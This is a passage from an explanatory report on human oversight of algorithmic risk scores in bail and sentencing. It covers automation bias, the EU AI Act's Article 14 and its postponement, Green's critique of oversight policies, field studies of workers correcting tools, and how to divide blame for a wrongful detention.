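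Missing outcomes are also a bigger problem after conviction. Defendants detained before trial are usually in jail for weeks or months, and researchers have to estimate what they would have done in that time if released. A prisoner may be away for years and come out older, jobless or treated for an addiction, so later behavior partly reflects the sentence. Comparing released prisoners with people who received probation therefore mixes the effects of prison with the judge's skill in choosing whom to imprison.

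Sentencing simulations therefore estimate a trade-off, but people must still decide whether to accept it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in Stevenson and Doleac's simulation for Virginia, always following the form reduced incarceration but slightly increased reoffending. Legislators who wanted to free prison space might accept that trade-off, and a judge who rejects it is not necessarily making a prediction error.

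### Human and AI combinations in general

People outside the courts also often fail to combine their own strengths with those of an AI system. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, by a small margin of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

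When people were better than the AI at a task, adding the AI tended to produce a combination that beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. This pattern, which the average hides, fits the bail studies. A likely reason is that someone who is good at a task is also better at recognizing when advice about it is wrong. That may be why a few mid-Atlantic judges beat the tool while most of their colleagues, who had the same power to override it, did not.

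The results also depended on the kind of task. Combining people with AI lowered performance in tasks that involved choosing between options, as a bail judge does. Combinations did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images. Most of the experiments took place outside working institutions, and their AI systems date from 2023 or earlier. Better AI will not necessarily remove the loss, because it will outperform people more often, and in these experiments human involvement tended to lower performance when the AI was the better of the two.

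## What a person needs in order to oversee a system and not merely approve its output

The judges in the mid-Atlantic city showed that the power to reject a score is not enough for good oversight. Sterz and colleagues, whose work Chiodo and colleagues summarize, propose four conditions: the overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgment, have the power to intervene effectively, and share the aims of the oversight. These conditions mostly describe the person, but a court also has to supply information, time and a way to learn from past decisions.

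### Six conditions in a courtroom

Judges nearly always have the authority to depart from a score, but they may lack the means to do so, for example where the county has no treatment program. Pretrial officers have less authority. Virginia, for example, caps their overrides at 15 percent.

A judge who departs from a score also needs information that the score does not reflect. Without it, she is making a second, probably worse, prediction from the same charges and convictions. She is likely to lack that information when no prosecutor attends, the defense lawyer has barely met the client, and the report contains little beyond the form. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes the underlying problem, which is that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions.

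A judge needs to understand the tool's limits, for example that a COMPAS score of 8 is a rank and that nearly half of the people New York labeled high-risk had no new arrest. Without this knowledge, a judge may read every file and still misjudge how far to rely on the score. But more explanation does not always help. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and one in which people who could see how a model worked became worse at spotting its mistakes. Other experiments suggest that seeing a risk score makes judges, law students and laypeople give risk more weight relative to other considerations, often without realizing it.

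Lack of time is easy to see in court. Esthappan's Judge Brown, for example, goes straight to the risk score when he is unprepared. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites studies in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely too much on automated advice.

Incentives matter because a judge may see a good reason to release someone and still be afraid to do it. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research in which people showed less automation bias when they were accountable to others, which they consider important for elected judges. Yet in the mid-Atlantic city, judges facing competitive elections became more likely to follow advice to detain. Accountability may reduce automation bias when people must justify how they reached a decision, because they then have a reason to look at the evidence. Judges who fear one terrible headline may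 instead choose whatever looks safest.

Judges get one-sided feedback on their bail decisions. A judge may hear when someone she released misses court or commits a crime, but she never learns which of the people she jailed would have done neither. She will therefore tend to conclude from experience that she is too lenient, even if most of her mistakes are needless detentions. A court could partly correct this by giving her a yearly report of how many people she released at each risk level attended court and committed no crime.

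### What five minutes allows

Hearings typically lasted five minutes in the courts Esthappan studied. If calling the case, listening to the lawyers and announcing the order take four of those minutes, the judge has one minute for the risk score. The Public Safety Assessment uses nine factors, so she could spend less than seven seconds on each and would have no time for the police officer's account of the arrest.

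Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes, enough to compare the form with the criminal record and ask why the defendant missed court. Each hearing grows to 14 minutes, and the day to 9 hours and 20 minutes.

The court could save time by checking only the defendants whom the tool flags as high-risk. In the invented court used earlier, that would be 14 of the 40, and the day would last just under five and a half hours. About 7 of the 14 would be false positives, so the judge would spend 126 extra minutes for a chance to correct about 7 errors. She will not recognize all of them, because many harmless people have bad records that the form shows accurately. If she recognizes one in four, each correction takes 72 extra minutes.

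That is a small burden compared with weeks in jail for someone who would have done no harm. But the court has to find two more hours of a judge's time each day, and the extra time would still do nothing about the five or so unflagged defendants who would reoffend.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

EU law makes some of these conditions legal duties. The consolidated text, published online as the European Commission's *Article 14*, has five paragraphs.

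Paragraph 1 requires providers, the companies or agencies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. A provider of bail software should therefore expect some judges to mistake a rank for a percentage.

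Under paragraph 3, the safeguards must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider may build them into the system or identify them for the deployer (the organization that uses the system) to carry out. For instance, a provider could specify that a judge should always have the criminal record next to the score.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

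| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for a judge with a risk score |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Know how often each label proves right, and notice if far more defendants than usual score high |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Know that people tend to rely too much on scores |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a number is a rank or a probability |
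| (d) | Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | Decide without the score or against it |
| (e) | Interrupt the system safely | Have a way to get a faulty tool suspended, since stopping it will not help once the score is in the file |

Paragraph 5 applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, and not to risk scores. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border authorities if the requirement would be disproportionate.

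Article 14 thus covers understanding and authority in some detail but does not mention caseloads, incentives or feedback. The European Commission's *Article 26* fills part of this gap by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". "Support" could reasonably include enough time. But the duty is harder to apply in courts than in companies. A company can move an employee who does not understand its software to other work, whereas a court administrator cannot easily take cases away from an independent judge for that reason.

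Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest of these safeguards. Green cites research showing that the bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and examine how hard the awareness requirement would be to enforce. A provider can prove that it issued a warning, but it has little control over a judge's working conditions.

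Chiodo and colleagues object that an overseer might have to be "superhuman" to protect fundamental rights under Article 14, because someone who sees only a finished score may be unable to tell whether the calculation violated any. They want the law to specify how the human should be involved, with at least the power to choose the result and ideally a say at earlier stages. Point (d) partly provides the power to choose, since it lets the overseer reverse an output, but this does not help a judge who cannot tell which outputs to reverse.

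### Which court systems, and from when

The European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, a page of worked examples, classifies as high-risk AI systems that criminal courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending. The AI Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but the exemption does not cover these tools because they profile people. A simple points form may still avoid the high-risk classification if it is not an AI system.

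Other tools for judges fall under a separate heading because of the danger that bias, error and opacity pose to rights such as a fair trial, as *Recital 61* in the Act's preamble explains. According to the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, software that drafts judgments is high-risk, as is software that selects precedents by analyzing the facts of a case, but transcription tools and systems that assign cases by workload are not. These examples appear to come from draft guidelines, so the final version could differ. IDPC's *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, describes the draft as the Commission's own interpretation.

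Drafting software is harder for a judge to override than a risk score. She can reject a score in a sentence, but if she rejects a draft judgment she has to write one herself, which uses up the time the software was supposed to save. One of the Commission's exempt examples avoids this problem because the judge writes the decision first, and the software then flags factual questions the draft seems to have missed.

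None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start for this group of systems on August 2, 2026, and articles from earlier in the year may still give that date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated July 8 and published on July 24, postponed Articles 14 and 26 to December 2, 2027. The stated reasons are delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national bodies to check compliance.

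Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A court that introduces a risk tool in 2027, before the December date, could use it for almost three years before Article 14 applied. The same regulation also weakened a general duty on training. Organizations no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but must take measures to help them develop that knowledge.

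### Green's case against relying on oversight

Article 14 assumes that a person with the right tools and training can oversee a system effectively. Green argues that such policies rest on a mistake and can do harm. The argument has four steps:

1. Governments allow algorithms in important decisions on condition that a person oversees them, which assumes that the person can catch errors.
2. The evidence shows that people usually cannot do this reliably.
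3. The condition therefore leaves most of the errors and biases in place.
4. It nevertheless reassures officials and the public, so agencies adopt flawed tools that they would otherwise have to improve or reject.

Green supports the claim about government policy with a survey of 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasize human discretion and 7 call for "meaningful" human input. The documents rarely cite evidence that oversight protects anyone, and the few that discuss research on how people work with algorithms mostly express doubts.

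Evidence from several fields suggests that people often misjudge how accurate a system's output is. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. In many experiments, people discounted accurate advice and followed inaccurate advice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate.

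Green uses Loomis to show how human oversight can lend legitimacy to a doubtful tool. The court had concerns about COMPAS but relied on judges' discretion and written cautions to address them. Green argues that if the court would not have allowed COMPAS without human oversight, there was little evidence to justify allowing it with oversight. Green also argues that oversight policies shift blame from the officials who chose the tool to the people who use it.

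The argument is strong against a government that adds a reviewer to make a bad tool acceptable. It fits bail courts less well, because judges were deciding bail long before risk scores existed and were not appointed to make an algorithm look safe. The claim about legitimacy also rests on examples. Testing it would require knowing which tools governments would have rejected if they could not have promised human oversight.

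Green does not recommend removing the human either, but proposes institutional oversight, which requires an agency to justify an algorithm before using it. The proposal would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency would assess how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can rely mainly on the algorithm. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions. Under this scheme, courts probably could not use a secret instrument such as COMPAS in sentencing.

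The agency would also have to test people and the algorithm together, first in experiments with laypeople and then with practitioners, and keep monitoring them after adoption. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

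This standard is demanding. The Dane County trial found no significant improvement when the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, so a similar result before adoption would have counted against using it. That seems reasonable if the aim is better decisions. But few counties could run such a trial, so most would need to rely on evidence from courts whose judges and hearings may be quite different.

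### When the screen showed the wrong score

De-Arteaga and colleagues' child welfare study is one of the best replies to Green's claim about people's abilities. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child will later be removed from home or be the subject of another report. If the removal score reaches 18, the screen labels the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

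The county later discovered that some database searches had wrongly returned zeros, so the screen sometimes displayed an incorrect score. The researchers could therefore compare how workers responded to correct and incorrect scores in real cases. Deliberately showing workers incorrect scores would have been unethical. The data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

The workers paid attention to the tool. They investigated 58 percent of the reports it would have labeled mandatory before its introduction, and 71 percent afterwards. But they did not always follow it. They investigated 66 percent of all reports that the screen labeled mandatory, and 57 percent of those where the label was wrong.

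They were better at noticing when the score understated the danger. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. More than half of the understated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the others. When scores were too high, they clearly resisted them only in the top band.

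These results show that people can sometimes correct an algorithm, but not that they can recognize every kind of error. The glitch distorted facts that the workers could see correctly in the county's records. A judge who has a defendant's accurate criminal record could similarly correct a score that counted a dismissed charge as a conviction. The study did not test whether people can tell when a correctly calculated prediction will turn out to be wrong, which is much harder. The workers may not have realized that any score was faulty, since they only had to give the call and the records some weight of their own to correct for the errors.

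De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could consult the original records, had time to do so, and had learned the job before the tool existed. Newer staff who have always had a score might do worse. A judge who gets the file as the clerk calls the case has the same authority but may have little chance to use the records.

Other field studies show experts correcting tools. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis by Cheng and colleagues in which the Allegheny workers' judgment narrowed the gap between investigation rates for Black and White children from the 20 percent the algorithm alone would have produced to 9 percent. In a trial at Georgia State University, about two-thirds of student advisers' interventions plausibly drew on facts the algorithm did not have. Green's evidence still gives good reason to doubt that oversight works by default, but these studies suggest it can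 work if staff have good information and some time.

### The MABA-MABA trap

Crootof and colleagues use the term "MABA-MABA trap" for the mistake of adding a human to fix whatever the machine does badly. The name comes from old engineering lists of what "men are better at", such as being flexible, and what "machines are better at", such as being consistent. Combining a human and a machine may not produce both strengths, because the combination has problems that neither has alone. For example, a pretrial officer may round up a doubtful answer because a judge will review the case, and the judge may trust the form because a trained officer filled it in.

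They advise regulating the whole human-machine system. For a bail court, this would mean rules on who checks the form, what else the judge receives, how long the hearing lasts and how well judges decide when they have the score. A rule that only requires a judge to make the final decision doesn't cover any of these.

Chiodo and colleagues sort the ways such systems fail into five types. The courtroom examples are added here:

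| Where the failure lies | Problems they list | Example in a bail court |
|---|---|---|
| AI components | Unexpected inputs or behavior | An update makes the software count dismissed charges as convictions |
| Process and workflow | Too little time, power or support | The report arrives as the hearing begins |
| Human-machine interface | Incomplete output, poor training | The judge takes a rank for a percentage |
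| The human | Automation bias, fatigue, lack of courage | The judge detains someone she believes is harmless |
| Outside circumstances | Unreasonable laws or public expectations | Voters expect that nobody on bail will ever commit a crime |

Accidents often combine several types of failure. The fire alarm at Notre-Dame in Paris, which did not use AI, detected the fire of April 2019, but the message sent to the monitoring office did not specify where the fire was. The employee on duty was on his third day in the job and working alone. He sent a guard to check, and the guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then called his manager, who did not answer at first. More than 30 minutes passed between the first alarm and the call to the fire brigade. An inquiry that stopped at "human error" would have missed the vague message, the lack of training and the rule that alarms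 must not alert the fire brigade automatically.

Frequent false alarms can also wear people down. In April 2025, two men allegedly brought guns into the Melbourne Cricket Ground past AI scanners and the staff who searched anyone the scanners flagged. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that the staff may have been tired and may have lost faith in scanners that were nearly always wrong. Judges who see many harmless people labeled high-risk could likewise come to ignore the label, even when it is right.

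### Practical measures and their evidence

Green cites experiments in which people working with algorithms got better results when they formed a view before seeing the algorithm's advice. A bail judge could write "release" or "detain" on the file before looking at the score. If that took 30 seconds, it would add 20 minutes to a day with 40 defendants. The drawback is that people tend to stick to their first answer, as Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment suggests, since participants changed only 7 percent of their predictions. The measure therefore makes most sense if the main worry is that judges will follow a weak tool. If the tool predicts better than most judges, recording a decision first could make them less willing to learn from it.

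Recording reasons for overrides gives reviewers something to examine, but Green lists written justification and supervisor approval among the measures that still need testing. Experts will override a tool even if they need approval, as workers in Allegheny County did when they closed about a third of the cases labeled mandatory. The county introduced the approval rule and the score together, so it is unclear whether the rule improved their choices. Requiring justification or approval for overrides also makes agreement easier, which may partly explain why a single point mattered so much at Virginia's cutoff. A court that wants honest judgments could ask judges for one sentence of explanation whether they follow the score or override it.

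Tracking override rates is easy and helps reveal patterns. Green recommends it as a check for racial disparities. If a judge rejects release recommendations for 15 percent of Black defendants and 9 percent of White defendants with similar scores, someone should find out why, although with 200 defendants in each group a gap of that size could still be chance. The overall rate is a much weaker measure of quality, because the better and worse judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode the tool about equally often. Setting a target rate would do harm, because a judge who had to override one case in ten could do so by picking cases at random.

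The evidence for showing people a score's uncertainty is weaker. In the experiment by Engel and Grgić-Hlača, warnings that the machine was not very accurate did not change people's bail decisions. A more concrete display, such as a note that 54 of every 100 people with this label were rearrested, might work better, but it would need its own test.

Lee and colleagues examined a related question in their experiment, although they did not show anyone how uncertain the scores were. A selective US university gave its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each of 19,545 applicants in the 2021–22 cycle. The researchers had built two similarly accurate models that gave different scores to more than 70 percent of applicants, and they randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. Showing officers the more favorable score made little difference to an applicant's chance of admission.

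The officers had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the university attached no cutoff or recommended decision to the score. A court could likewise give judges a score without a recommendation, which would probably reduce the harm from arbitrary differences between models. But if officers pay too little attention to a score for its errors to do harm, accurate scores will not help much either. For accurate scores to improve decisions, a court has to let them change some outcomes, so its judges need the records and the time to notice when a score is wrong.

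## Why keep a human, and who answers for the decision

A court could have good reasons to keep a judge even if the judge never improved on the risk score. Defendants may want somebody to listen to them, explain the order, or answer for it if it is wrong. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers might intend for a person in the loop, and complain that lawmakers rarely specify which one they want. The courtroom examples are this report's own.

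| Role | What the person is there to do | Example in a criminal court |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adapt a general result to unusual circumstances, or counter bias | A judge notices that the form counts a dismissed charge |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A judge decides from the file while the software is down |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision more acceptable | A judge explains why the defendant must stay in jail |
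| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | A judge hears the defendant speak before passing sentence |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | A judge signs the order and later faces the voters |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that somebody has done something about automation | An official initials every score sheet |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Nobody stays in jail until a judge has signed the order |
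| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | An officer fills in a form that a computer could complete |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | An officer turns a defendant's answers into entries on the form |

One person can fill several of these roles, but each requires different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies a decision must understand how the system reached it but needn't be able to change it, and someone who is there only to take the blame need only be present.

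### Catching errors

The most familiar argument for keeping a judge runs as follows:

1. Risk instruments make mistakes that harm people.
2. Someone who examines each case can catch some of those mistakes in time.
3. Therefore, someone should examine each case before the decision takes effect.

Michigan's unemployment agency provides some evidence for the second premise. Its software, MIDAS, flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they didn't reply. No human took part. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93 percent of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent in cases a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have been different to begin with, and 44 percent is still a terrible error rate. Even so, after a class action, the state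 agreed to involve people in every finding of fraud.

The main objection to human review is that reviewers make mistakes too. In the invented court, the tool classifies 690 of 1,000 defendants correctly and 310 wrongly. A reviewer who fixes one in ten of the wrong results corrects 31. If the reviewer also reverses one in twenty of the right ones, that adds about 35 new errors, and the court would have done slightly better without review. This is a realistic worry, because most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their tool.

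Defenders of review can reply that some errors, such as a false entry on the form, are much easier for people to recognize than others. The argument then supports having a judge check facts and look for unusual circumstances, but gives little support for second-guessing ordinary predictions. If correcting errors is the only reason to keep a judge, there is no reason to keep one who makes outcomes worse.

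### Having someone to hold accountable

Jailing someone is a use of public power, and somebody has to answer for it. Software can't be ashamed, lose an election or face discipline, so many people conclude that a person must make the decision.

Courts have used this reasoning in their rules on generative AI, the kind that writes text. Quebec's courts adopted guidelines that describe it as having "neither judgment nor conscience" and as subject to no form of accountability, according to Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*. Judges there may not blame an error on the tool. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports a similar position statement by Sir Colin Birss, the UK judiciary's lead judge for AI, under which judges must review, verify and approve every AI output they use, and remain "fully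 accountable".

The premises require someone to answer for the decision, but that could be the person who wrote the rule, so they don't show that a human must review each case. Kentucky's supreme court extended automatic release across the state, and it could be asked to defend that program even though no judge looked at the individual cases.

A defendant needs someone he can ask about his own case and who can correct mistakes in it. Whoever wrote the rule can answer for the general pattern but usually knows nothing about him. The person he asks can answer for the decision only if they had real control over it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two conditions for assigning responsibility to a human. "Tracking" means the system's behavior responds to that person's reasons, and "tracing" means the behavior can be followed back to someone who understood it and could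 influence it. A judge who can reject a COMPAS score has influence over the outcome, so she can fairly answer for her order. She can't fairly answer for the score, because its maker keeps the weights secret and she doesn't understand how the software produced it.

### Judgment by a person

The argument from dignity makes a larger claim:

1. The state owes respect to everyone it punishes or detains.
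2. It fails to show that respect if it treats someone as a set of data and nobody considers the person.
3. Therefore, a person must judge the defendant, even if software would predict more accurately.

Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of the argument for keeping a human decision-maker. In the strong version, having a human decide is respectful in itself, because an automated decision reduces the defendant to what the legal scholar Lee Bygrave calls a "data shadow". In the weaker version, the human matters because of what they do, such as listening to the defendant's account and letting him dispute the decision. They also cite work by Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson on "role-reversible judgment", the idea that people who judge others should be open to being judged themselves.

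Tal Zarsky, another legal scholar they cite, calls the strong version "neo-Luddite". He thinks people's dignity is better served by assurances that the process is precise, effective and free of discrimination. This view is appealing when bail courts are crowded. A man who loses his job after a needless week in jail may take little comfort in knowing that a human misjudged him in five minutes.

Supporters can answer that people care about how the state treats them as well as about the result, and that losing after a fair hearing is different from losing without one. This answer only justifies keeping a judge who listens. A judge who signs the order without looking up has not given the person a hearing. To protect dignity, judges therefore need time and a willingness to be persuaded. They do not need to make better predictions, so a society that keeps them for this reason may have to accept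 more mistakes.

Public opinion would be a risky basis for keeping a human in the decision. A 2021 study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman found that people saw decisions as less legitimate when AI played a larger part in them, but that the source of the data mattered far more than who or what decided. Legal Cheek reports that Sir Geoffrey Vos, until recently one of England's most senior judges, has said the public is likely to accept AI decisions in time. If that happens, current attitudes would no longer be a reason to keep a human, but the argument from what defendants are owed would still apply.

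### Aims that no score contains

A criminal sentence has to serve several aims, but a risk score measures only the chance of future offending. The aims can conflict, and since the score can't determine how to balance them, a person should do so, according to this argument.

One objection is that officials could put the other aims into a formula too. Sentencing guidelines already do something like this when they assign numbers to the seriousness of a crime and the length of a defendant's criminal record. If a commission can decide in advance how serious a burglary is, a computer can apply that decision.

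That is true of ordinary burglaries, but no commission can foresee everything that might affect what someone deserves. Crootof and colleagues give the example of medical software that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate may be excellent for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness, who would refuse a transfusion. Similarly, a court might face a woman who stole money to escape a violent partner. A general rule could treat her theft like any other, so she needs someone with the authority to decide that her case is different.

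A judge in this role adapts the result to the case and explains the choice. Her work begins after the instrument's prediction, so she could accept it without question and still be indispensable. This argument for keeping a judge is much weaker at bail hearings, where the decision depends mostly on risk.

### The case for more automation

The argument against keeping a human begins with inconsistency, since a defendant's freedom can depend on who is on duty. In Harris County, Texas, two magistrates given similar bail cases agreed only slightly more often than if each had flipped a coin. A formula gives the same answer to the same facts at any time, and it doesn't become harsher after a shocking case the day before.

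More automation might also reduce both jailing and misconduct, as a rough calculation with the averages from the mid-Atlantic city shows. If judges release 830 of 1,000 defendants, about 132 of those released will miss court or be arrested. If the tool chooses which 830 to release, the figure is about 112. Releasing all 1,000 would produce about 147, so the 170 people the tool ranks as riskiest add about 35 cases, or roughly one for every five people. Releasing the 50 least risky of those 170 as well would add at most 10 or so cases, for a total of about 122. Compared with the judges' decisions, that would mean 50 fewer people in jail and about 10 fewer cases of misconduct.

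These averages have wide margins of error, and they depend on estimates of what jailed people would have done if released. Still, the calculation gives anyone who cares about needless detention a reason other than saving money to limit judges' discretion.

Letting the tool decide also harms some defendants in a way the totals don't show. The tool can reduce misconduct while releasing more people only by jailing some defendants whom the judges would have released. Those people would lose their liberty because of a score, with no judge to persuade, so the objection from dignity applies fully to them. That objection hardly applies to an automatic rule that only releases people, but such a rule would not reduce misconduct, because it would never detain anyone the judges released.

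Applying a rule consistently is also only as valuable as the rule itself. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, analyzed ProPublica's COMPAS data and found that regression models of the same general kind as COMPAS made the racial bias in the data worse. They attribute part of this to the use of rearrests as a measure of crime. They also cite research in which COMPAS was right about 65 percent of the time, roughly as often as people with no expertise in criminal justice.

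Supporters of automation can reply that bias in a formula is easier to find and repair than the biases of 60 judges. That is a good reply only if the formula's owner lets outsiders examine it. Based on the evidence about bail, the case for automation is strong where the tool is public, locally tested and used to release people. The case is much weaker for detention, and weaker still for sentencing, where reducing misconduct is only one of the aims.

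### UN and UNESCO positions

In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, Margaret Satterthwaite (2025), the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argues that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal requires access to a human judge. The UN's Human Rights Committee treats the right to such a tribunal as absolute, so if Satterthwaite's reading is correct, a government couldn't justify replacing judges by pointing to shorter delays or better predictions.

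Her reading is an interpretation, however, and her recommendations do not bind states. The treaties guarantee a tribunal without specifying that its members must be human, probably because their drafters imagined no alternative. A Polish journal article, *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human"), finds the same implied right in the European Convention on Human Rights and argues that it should be made explicit.

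The judges Satterthwaite consulted agreed that AI must never replace a human in making final decisions, but for different reasons. Some thought family cases needed human understanding. Others believed that a criminal defendant's dignity could be guaranteed only if a human determined guilt. Still others said that AI cannot reason and so cannot give a reasoned decision. This last reason is the least secure because, unlike the argument about dignity, it depends on what software can do, which changes quickly.

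She is also wary of uniformity as a goal. Chinese courts adopted AI partly to standardize their work, and their tools monitor judges' decisions and give judges an incentive to conform. Such systems can make rulings more consistent, but they can also increase political control over judges.

She recommends that predictive analytics never be used "as a basis for prosecution or detention", which is stricter than anything in Loomis. The phrase "a basis" suggests that a score should not count toward detention even as one factor among several. A judge could apparently still use a low score as a reason for release.

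UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, scheduled the launch of its guidelines on AI in courts for December 4, 2025, in London. The guidelines contain 15 principles and recommendations for both court organizations and individual judges, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*. CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* describes them as a non-binding reference for national rules. In a 2023 UNESCO survey cited by Satterthwaite, up to 44 percent of judges and other court professionals had used AI for work, but only 9 percent said their organization had issued guidelines on it.

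UNESCO's guidelines treat AI as a support for legal reasoning, never a substitute. According to *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts*, a note by the law firm Marval, courts should not delegate judicial functions or let automated systems have "decisive influence" over decisions. The word "decisive" raises the same difficulty as "determinative" did in Wisconsin. *La justicia en la era de la inteligencia artificial*, a column in the newspaper Cuarto Poder, lists accountability and the ability to contest results among the principles.

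Under either position, having a human present is not enough. Satterthwaite warns that tools that assist judges are extremely hard to separate from tools that interfere with their decisions, since a judge may disregard evidence that a summary leaves out. She calls verification a "myth" in some settings. A judge can't look inside an opaque system for flawed data, and saves no time if she repeats the tool's work herself.

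### The moral crumple zone

Rules that make judges fully accountable for AI outputs are reasonable if judges can check those outputs. In 2023, Lord Justice Birss used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment and took full personal responsibility for the text. He already knew the answer to the question he gave it, so he could easily have spotted a mistake. A judge who receives a risk score calculated by a secret method is much less able to do so.

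*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the danger that a human will take the blame for a system's failure despite having had limited control over it, while the technology's reputation survives. The people who designed, bought or installed the system may also escape attention. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Crootof and colleagues describe a 2017 collision between the US Navy destroyer USS John McCain and another vessel, in which ten sailors died. The ship's navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain had put it into manual mode, unaware that this removed several safeguards. Control of the steering then passed between stations without the crew realizing it. The notice showing which station had control was so small that two helmsmen missed it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. It then agreed to spend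 almost $500 million over a decade on fitting its destroyers with a revised version of the system.

The person in the crumple zone may also have done something wrong. In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian. Chiodo and colleagues recount that the software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, failed to identify what it had detected, and warned the employee at the wheel only 0.2 seconds before impact. The employee had been looking down, allegedly at a phone. The employee was held criminally and civilly liable, while Uber faced no liability despite evidence of a poor safety culture. Even someone who thinks the employee was at fault can find that division of blame indefensible.

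Judges have more power than a test driver and better protection. American judges are generally immune from lawsuits for damages over their rulings, so they face blame mainly in newspapers and elections. A risk score can expose them to blame for someone else's mistake, but they can also use it to deflect blame, including for their own mistakes. Some of the judges Esthappan interviewed used a score to justify an unpopular release.

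### One wrongful detention

Suppose a man named Reed is arrested for theft in a county that uses a commercial risk-scoring tool whose method is secret. The year before, a court had postponed one of his hearings because he was in the hospital. The vendor's software counts the postponement as a missed court date, which raises his score from 4 to 6. The county's pretrial agency recommends detention for scores of 6 or higher.

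Reed tells the pretrial officer about the hospital, but the form has no box for it and she leaves it out of her report. At the hearing, his lawyer mentions it in one sentence. The judge, who has five minutes and a recommendation in front of her, orders him detained. He spends 19 days in jail and loses his job before anyone finds the mistake.

| Who | What they controlled | What they did wrong |
|---|---|---|
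| Vendor | How the software reads court records | Had known about the error for five months and warned nobody |
| Agency | The choice of instrument and the cutoff | Never checked a sample of scores against court records |
| Officer | What the judge reads about Reed | Left out the hospital stay |
| Judge | Whether Reed goes to jail | Asked no questions after his lawyer raised it |

The vendor deserves the most blame for the false entry. It knew about the error, nobody else could fix it, and fixing it would have protected every defendant in every county using the software. The agency is at fault for letting the score affect people's liberty without checking whether it was accurate. Choosing 6 as the cutoff was not in itself a fault, since any cutoff leaves somebody just on the wrong side. The officer and the judge had less power over the system but knew more about Reed, and a phone call from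 either could have kept him out of jail.

The blame doesn't divide neatly into percentages, though a court awarding damages might have to assign them. Any one of the four could have prevented the detention, and the vendor is no less at fault because the judge was careless too. How much blame each bears also depends on the facts. If Reed's lawyer had said nothing, the judge would bear little of it, and whoever decided that five minutes was enough would bear more. If the officer had attached a letter from the hospital and the judge had ignored it, the judge would be mainly to blame for the order.

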